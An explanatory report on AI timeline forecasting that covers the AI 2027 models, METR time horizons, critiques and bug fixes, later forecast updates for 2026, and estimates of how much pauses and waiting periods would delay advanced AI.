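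The forecast uses a 25x speed-up for the superhuman researcher because two other methods gave 26x and 24x. One started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers about working with a tenth of their computing power, and the other from a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the same estimated factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best.

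### Extending METR's time horizon

The date of the superhuman coder comes from a trend line in METR's time horizon. To find a model's horizon, METR gives it software tasks that skilled people have already been timed on, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time those people needed. The horizon is usually the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The forecasters used 80% instead, which typically gives a horizon about a fifth as long.

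AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. They expected it to double every 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven-month doubling since 2019 and a faster recent trend. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 working hours, or six weeks. Lifland guessed higher, at ten working years with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, mostly because real projects are messier than METR's tasks.

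They were also unsure whether later doublings would be easier. Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might need fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. Lifland put a 45% probability on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, 45% on all doublings taking the same time, and 10% on each taking 10% longer. The table shows how long it would take to reach the two thresholds under each assumption, before counting any help from AI.

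| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 250 hours | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 5.9 years |
| Lifland: 20,000 hours | 3.1 years | 6.1 years | 14 years |

If doublings get easier, an 80-fold disagreement about the threshold costs only about eight months. If they get harder, it costs eight years.

AI's help then shortens these times. Lifland and Jurkovic both assumed that AI made software progress about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025. For a superhuman coder, Jurkovic assumed 5.5 times and Lifland 8.5 times. The multiplier rises between those points as AI gets closer to the milestone.

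They also built a more complicated version, which Lifland trusted more. It starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks, and then adds the time needed to cross a list of gaps between that benchmark and real work. The gaps include handling large codebases, working without automatic feedback and becoming cheap enough to run in large numbers. Lifland's median estimates add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress.

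Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch estimated the same gaps at about 75 months. They allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without automatic feedback, compared with Lifland's six. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* reports that their median date for superhuman coding was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

A list of gaps also depends on how well the forecaster knows what the job requires. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that such forecasts have a poor record because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed only about three to six months for gaps they hadn't thought of.

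### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a critique of these models. He mainly criticized the curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028 whatever its starting value, even 15 nanoseconds.

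AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. This is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on how quickly doublings get easier, which nobody has measured. Lifland later tested the 10% figure by guessing the relative difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his guesses implied. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30% less.

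AI Futures Project also defends the general shape of the curve. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if one is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group now thinks 45% was too low a probability for this kind of growth. The argument leaves open whether the faster growth would start before the superhuman coder arrives, and whether it would be gradual enough to see in advance.

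titotal found a clearer mistake by running the model backwards. It implied that AI's multiplier had been below 1 a few years earlier, as if AI had been slowing research down. The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the multiplier between the present and the superhuman coder. With Lifland's figures of 1.1x and 8.5x, the code gave 3.06x at the halfway point, when he had intended 1.87x. Since the model credits software with half of all progress, overall progress at that point ran at twice the old pace instead of 1.4 times.

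Fixing the bug alone pushed the median for the superhuman coder back by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid each critic $500. It also apologised for a widely shared graph of a separate, simplified curve that readers could easily have mistaken for the model's output.

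The remaining disagreement is about whether people should base decisions on such models. titotal showed that several very different curves fit the past data about equally well, and concluded that nobody should make life decisions based on one of them. The AI Futures Project accepted the point about the curves but disagreed with the conclusion. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who has to assume something about when general AI will arrive. Ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it is far away. He is right that people can't avoid making an assumption, but that is a reason to consider a wide range of dates, and it doesn't particularly support the model's median.

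### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced both calculations with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It runs thousands of simulations with different settings and tracks effective compute, so growth in chips, researchers and AI assistance all feed into the same quantity.

In the first stage of the AI Futures Project's model, AI automates coding. Much as before, AI Futures Project starts from METR's trend and guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, but the horizon now depends on effective compute instead of the date. The trend can therefore flatten if companies run short of chips, or steepen if AI speeds up research. The forecaster also sets how much less progress each doubling of the horizon needs than the last. The median setting is 8% less, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

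The next stage runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Faster coding soon stops helping much because the company runs out of chips for experiments. The pace then depends on how quickly AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run. This stage is short if AI already has good research taste when it masters coding.

After that, people no longer contribute, and the forecast depends on whether each improvement in research taste makes the next one come faster. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but each further improvement takes more research to find. With Lifland's median settings, the second effect is stronger, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the last. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and growing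 supplies of chips add to progress in all of them.

With those settings, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland used his own judgement to raise these figures to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips. But he moved the date for the Automated Coder later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. A similar adjustment had helped him before. In April 2025 his preferred model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he had forecast 2030.

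### Why coding automation moved back

With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings of the horizon got easier, or September 2028 if they stayed equally hard. The new model puts it in December 2031, three to five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
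|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI's help before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute, as well as labour, as an input to software progress | 1 year |
| Updated settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The two-year delay comes from correcting two errors in the old model. It left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. It also overestimated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. A bug accounts for about half of that overestimate, and an optimistic method of filling in values accounts for the rest.

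Counting experiment compute weakens the speed-up too, so assumptions about AI's help with research explain two to three years of the five.

The group reports that changes to its modelling moved its views more than new data did. The date slipped from 2027 to 2031 mainly because the group learned that its earlier method gave AI's early help too much weight, and mostly not because AI made disappointing progress in 2025.

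### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons as the main anchor for its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues explain that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate how far away an Automated Coder is.

Their favourite is coding uplift, the method behind Kokotajlo's date of May 2028. It extrapolates the excess over 1x:

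months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's inputs of 2x, 20x and five months give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months from August 2026.

The advantage of this method over extrapolating time horizons is that the threshold hardly affects the date. The full model implies that an Automated Coder provides an uplift of 32x, and using that figure instead of 20x delays the forecast by less than four months. The doubling time matters much more. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that jump came from one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. A doubling time of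 3.5 months would bring the Automated Coder forward to November 2027.

The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship, assuming slower growth in future, to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and the revenue that matches an Automated Coder is another guess.

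For Kokotajlo, all three anchors gave nearly the same date. The group found this somewhat encouraging, but one person chose the settings for all three, and the group acknowledges that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

Different people using the same model still get quite different dates. After adding their own adjustments, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. (The group moved its dates forward in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic.)

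The August version also takes into account that a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. The earlier version let improvements take effect at once, and correcting this made very fast progress after automation less likely.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing just one could move its date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter is the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate it precisely.

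He therefore built a smaller model in about 15 hours, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026. It has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all. If *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, then:

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (human labour / (1 − *f*))^*α* × compute^*ζ* / efficiency^*β*

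Dividing by 1 − *f* represents AI's help. When AI can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, and each remaining task gets twice as much labour. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and compute matter, and *β* is again the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The automated share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

Kwa made three deliberately cautious assumptions: AI never automates every task, progress on one task can't make up for slow progress on another (as in Amdahl's law), and the trend in capabilities has no built-in acceleration. He also left out any separate gain from superhuman research taste. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032.

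A hand calculation shows where that date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026. At the midpoints of his ranges, raising that share to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Compute initially grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, the two-million-fold increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031.

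AI's help with research hardly appears in this calculation, and its effect in the model is not very large. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. But *α* is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so research goes only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as it would without AI. This speed-up mostly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the simulations, software efficiency grows very fast but at a declining rate, so a forecaster can predict 2032 without believing in an accelerating feedback loop.

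Kwa's date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Both would have to be unfavourable to delay 99% automation beyond 2036. He puts little weight on the exact year because he hadn't thought much about the parameter values. He also couldn't test the model against past data, since AI automated hardly any research before 2025.

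### Measured inputs and judgement

All of these models combine some data with many guesses. The table separates the two for the inputs that matter most.

| Input | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | How existing models do on METR's tasks | The horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether doublings get easier |
| Coding uplift | Trials and staff surveys, which disagree | The true uplift today, its growth rate and the level at the Automated Coder |
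| Revenue | Sales so far | How growth will slow, and the level at the Automated Coder |
| Computing power and staff | Past growth, roughly | Growth after about 2029 |
| Share of research automated | Very little | Today's share, and how fast it rises with capability |
| Research taste | Small surveys comparing median and top researchers | How fast AI improves, especially beyond the best people |
| *AI 2027*'s human-only years and multipliers | A few small surveys | Nearly everything else |

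Even the measured inputs have problems. Kokotajlo notes that METR tended to use more skilled people to time its longer tasks, which distorts comparisons between short and long ones. METR's curve-fitting method can also give a model a shorter horizon because it did better on some tasks. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and time. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would most need to know whether the trend was still exponential.

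More data would improve some of the guesses, though no study can measure the uplift or revenue at a milestone that nobody has reached. Kokotajlo wanted a good study of coding uplift every six months. Kwa suggested giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, to see how quickly the automated share is rising.

### When computing power and hiring slow down

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has argued that the growth in computing power and in the number of AI researchers must slow around 2030. If computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be 14,000 times as large after ten years, and chip factories, power supplies and investors could hardly keep up. So unless AI starts to speed up its own development before about 2030, progress will slow.

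All of the models include some version of this slowdown. Lifland and Jurkovic halved the growth of computing power from 2029 and the part of progress driven by people from about 2028. *Comments on AI 2027* considers even that implausibly optimistic. In Kwa's model, the workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Annual growth in compute falls from 2.6-fold to twofold in 2030 and keeps falling slowly for decades.

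Kwa's equation shows how much more AI would then have to contribute. At the midpoints of his ranges, research output has to grow about 2.8-fold a year to keep software efficiency growing fivefold a year. Before 2029, hiring and new chips supply a factor of 2.2 a year, so AI has to supply about 1.3. In 2030, they supply only 1.6, so AI would have to supply about 1.7.

The slowdown in the growth of chips and staff is one reason forecasts have such long tails. Each year before the slowdown brings a lot of progress, so the chance of reaching a milestone in any one of those years is fairly high. If AI is still some way short of the milestone when growth slows, the remaining progress can take much longer. This helps explain how Lifland could give about even odds of arrival by 2030 and still allow a 10% chance that it comes after 2070.

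Slower growth in computing power need not delay automation by decades. The median simulation in METR's model includes such a slowdown and still reaches 99% automation in 2032, because computing power keeps growing and AI has by then taken over much of the research. Kwa thinks a delay of decades would require either a deliberate slowdown or a combination of slower growth in chips and staff, no new breakthroughs, and nothing else for companies to scale up.

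## The forecasts for 2027 and the response to them

In August 2026, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that the speed-up had already reached that level, so the group published new forecasts on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think any errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

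In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), with a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. All of the update's authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%, which is high for the later milestone. For example, a forecaster who gave SAR a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 45% chance would be assuming that, if SAR arrives in time, there is a 75% chance that TED-AI follows by the end of the same year. METR did not study the step from SAR to TED-AI.

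### Six dates for SAR

Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods and one full simulation.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimates | February 2027 | METR's estimates |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | The recent speed-up, or staff reports |
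| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's records of its own work |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | An assumed software intelligence explosion |
| Staff-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |

The research taste method makes the fewest assumptions about feedback. It supposes that AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration, until it is good enough for SAR. That happens in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the settings. The cause of the recent rise in pace doesn't matter much here. If extra chips for experiments caused much of it, as Tadepalli argues, the trend still reaches SAR in 2027 provided Anthropic can keep adding chips.

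The method based on staff reports gives the latest date. If reported uplift kept growing at its March-to-October rate, it would reach about 280x by mid-2028. If staff always overrate their speed by a factor of 1.5, correcting for this delays any given level of uplift by less than three months. An error in the growth rate would matter far more. Lifland and colleagues think self-reports may be too optimistic, but assuming steady exponential growth may be too cautious.

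The automation levels are Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI does under various degrees of human supervision. The share done with only high-level supervision was 1% in March and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about November 2027, close to the group's date, while an S-shaped curve reaches 99% in April 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and even at 100% the work would still need human supervision.

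Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must recently have been adding more to research uplift than earlier points did. If a point used to raise uplift by 3% and now raises it by 8%, for example, the index method assumes that the percentage will keep rising at the same rate. Using staff reports for past uplift gives a forecast of December 2027. Assuming that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago gives July, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within the last year, which makes the trend steeper.

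In Davidson's toy model, a software intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence in about a year. SAR would have to come first, so the group infers a date in 2027. But Davidson thinks such an explosion may or may not happen, so this date deserves less weight than the others.

### Filtering the simulations

The full model gives the earliest date, a median of February 2027 for SAR. To get it, the group kept its August settings and discarded every simulation in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimates. In the typical case, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026.

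Some evidence from August makes that level of research taste more believable. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland had already raised his estimate of how fast taste improves because of that work.

The date also depends on how recently the speed-up began. SAR arrives later if the group includes only simulations in which AI's contribution was also 1.2x in May. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is fast, but most simulations that reach 1.7x by November are rising even faster by then.

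A more serious problem is that filtering treats 1.7x as a fact. Suppose a forecaster fully trusted Kokotajlo's August model and so gave a 4% chance to a true multiplier of 1.7x and a 96% chance to 1.3x. If METR would have reported a doubling 80% of the time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second, its report should raise the chance of 1.7x only to 14%. If METR would have reported a doubling only 5% of the time in the second case, the chance rises to 40%. To raise it further, the forecaster has to trust METR's measurement more than the model.

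That may well be reasonable, since the model had never been tested this way, but it makes the model's predictions of what happens next doubtful. Filtering the simulations corrects the model if only its settings were wrong, but if its structure was wrong, the surviving simulations may match November by accident. Lifland and colleagues looked into both possibilities and reached no strong conclusions.

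### How independent the dates are

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the group used the filtered simulations to judge which settings for it were plausible. Both methods also take the recent pace of progress from METR's assessment. The labour uplift date and one of the index method's two dates come from staff reports. Only Anthropic's automation levels add a separate set of data, and those also come from inside Anthropic.

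The six methods are therefore closer to two or three pieces of evidence, all from one company. An error in METR's estimate would move several of the dates at once. Anthropic may also be unusual, since METR's estimate of the acceleration was lower when it included other developers' models.

### Superintelligence within a year

Four days before the group's update, Cotra had drawn an even more dramatic conclusion from METR's findings. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She reasoned that researchers who now do a year's work in a month will speed up further as AI improves, and that their faster work will improve AI sooner.

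Anthropic's pace doubled during a year in which its models made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. As a rough calculation, suppose the pace doubles again with every further two years' worth. Starting from double speed, Anthropic would make 3.4 years' worth of progress in the next twelve months and finish the year at 6.5 times the old pace. Superintelligence would arrive within the year only if it was less than 3.4 years away at the old pace. If the pace instead doubled with each single year's worth of progress, Anthropic would reach superintelligence in under nine months, however far away it was, as long as the pattern held.

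One disputed doubling isn't enough to choose between these rates or to show that the pace will keep rising. Cotra fairly calls the extrapolation "naive." It is useful mainly for showing how soon superintelligence could arrive if nothing interrupts the loop.

### Where other forecasters stand

Other people's forecasts for late 2026 differ widely, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
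|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Tadepalli | 22 November | Superintelligence in 2027 | Unlikely |
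| Patel | 24 November | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November | AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November | AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 | About 20% |

Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks on the situation and an interview to Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He says a takeover could happen within 6–12 months, which is a weaker claim than saying he expects one.

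Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project less than the table suggests. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, with no effort to slow down, nobody had built something close to SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, when it is only a realistic possibility. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates, so he thinks a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

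Patel's date is surprising because he has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He still thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that GPT-6 can automate white-collar work, but he expects automated research to supply the missing abilities.

Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who agreed more than he had expected. Both thought even a 20% chance before 2029 justified serious planning. Their expectations for 2027 are easier to check than their probabilities. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

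The panel's medians are about two decades later than most of the November dates. Its members answered before METR's assessment and most of the year's results in mathematics, so some would presumably give earlier dates now. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Company leaders have given early dates for some time. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the company credit for making a prediction, but argued that it was unlikely to come true and wished that Anthropic had also predicted some earlier steps. Todd offers a rule of thumb for such claims, based on the previous eighteen months, when things that company leaders expected within six months tended to take between six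 and eighteen. Stretching a long forecast in the same way is risky, but by early 2025 several leaders had predicted general AI within five years, and the rule would turn those predictions into a range from 2030 to 2040.

### Whether forecasters move in only one direction

Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's assessment "suspiciously asymmetric". Some wrote that the results made them feel physically ill. Yet the same month also brought OpenAI's survey of its researchers and Google DeepMind's return to the front rank, which he considers evidence against a large speed-up. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but grew less comfortable with them as he thought about them and saw the newer evidence.

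His complaint implies a useful test of whether someone is treating METR's work as evidence. If they would move their SAR forecast a year earlier on learning that Anthropic's pace had doubled, they should have been ready to move it later on learning that the pace had barely changed.

Mowshowitz has a different explanation for why the forecasts all moved in the same direction. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months, and he thinks people didn't take that seriously enough at first and are now correcting for it. On this view, a large change in November is a sign that forecasters changed their estimates too little in the spring. Both explanations can be true, each for different people.

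The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In July 2025, Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2033, after he accounted for errors in the group's first model and METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. By November, his median was 2035. In December, the group's new model also gave a later date for coding automation.

The next three revisions all moved the forecasts earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The main reason was that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected. Both had assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

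Part of that revision came from a sensible change of opinion, not from measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Assuming a constant doubling time of four months, this change accounts for about six months of the revision, or roughly a third of the total.

In August the group said its dates were slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. The group's next revision, in November, was much larger. If each revision were as likely to move the dates earlier as later, three in a row would go in the same direction one time in four, so the record isn't strong evidence of a bias. It does suggest that the group may have reacted too weakly in the spring, as Mowshowitz thinks others did.

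### Grading *AI 2027*

The group can also check its forecasts against events, because *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

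The score depends on how the group combined the predictions. Averaging categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures. By July, with more data, a preliminary score had risen to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

The conversion from a score to a date is simple. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and had coding automation arriving at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later:

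arrival date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder arrives around the end of July 2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Kokotajlo used this calculation as another method for his August forecast and moved his date one month earlier because of it.

The formula stretches the whole scenario evenly, including the later part in which AI speeds up research enormously. With a 65% score, the step from coding automation to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and hiring to grow more slowly. A scenario could also match events closely for two years and then fail when the feedback loop was supposed to take over. An average of early benchmark scores and data-centre sizes is of little use for predicting that failure.

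In February, AI's uplift to research, the measure most important to the speed-up argument, was at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while revenue at the leading AI companies was at 80%. Revenue has since exceeded the prediction. In August, the group said that part of the shortfall in uplift arose because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

By November, on the group's reading of METR's assessment, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, research speed-up had been one of the scenario's weakest predictions. AI improved a great deal between the two grades, but some of the change probably comes from the different methods, because the group based the February grade on its own estimate of uplift and the November grade on METR's study of a single company.

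The group also got other predictions wrong. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would be with the public, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but as far as the group could tell, this had not happened. These errors matter less for the date of general AI, but they bear on whether governments will step in to slow it down.

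### What "no deliberate slowdown" leaves out

The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about this. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. The group then decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible.

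Forecasting the actual date therefore also requires an estimate of the chance of a slowdown. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without intervention, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2027, the overall chance of SAR in 2027 is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The condition also makes the forecast harder to score, because if a slowdown happens and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, nobody will know whether it otherwise would have.

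Lifland and colleagues want the slowdown that their forecast excludes. They think companies are not on track to align a SAR, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

So far, companies have done much less. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

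The effect on the arrival of general AI is far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate gives a slightly low figure. Research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help its researchers would have had from the new model during those six weeks. If that model would have made progress 5–7% faster, 42 days without it would set progress back by two to three days.

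This estimate covers only the postponed training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement, and a commenter replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the postponement. If a tenth of the researchers moved, and labour and experiment compute contribute equally to software progress, that progress would be about 5% slower, a loss of nearly three weeks' progress over a year.

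Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. For the estimates, Lifland assumes that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. For the 60-to-90-day version, Lifland also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
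|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

TED-AI is delayed more than SAR because more models go through the waiting period before it arrives. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the one they are waiting for. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't test whether the model is right.

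In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might add a year or two. If the relation between Gould and Bostock's two results stayed linear, one extra year would require a wait of about six months for each model. Lifland thinks a slowdown of several years is necessary to make the risk very small. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an agreement between the two countries.
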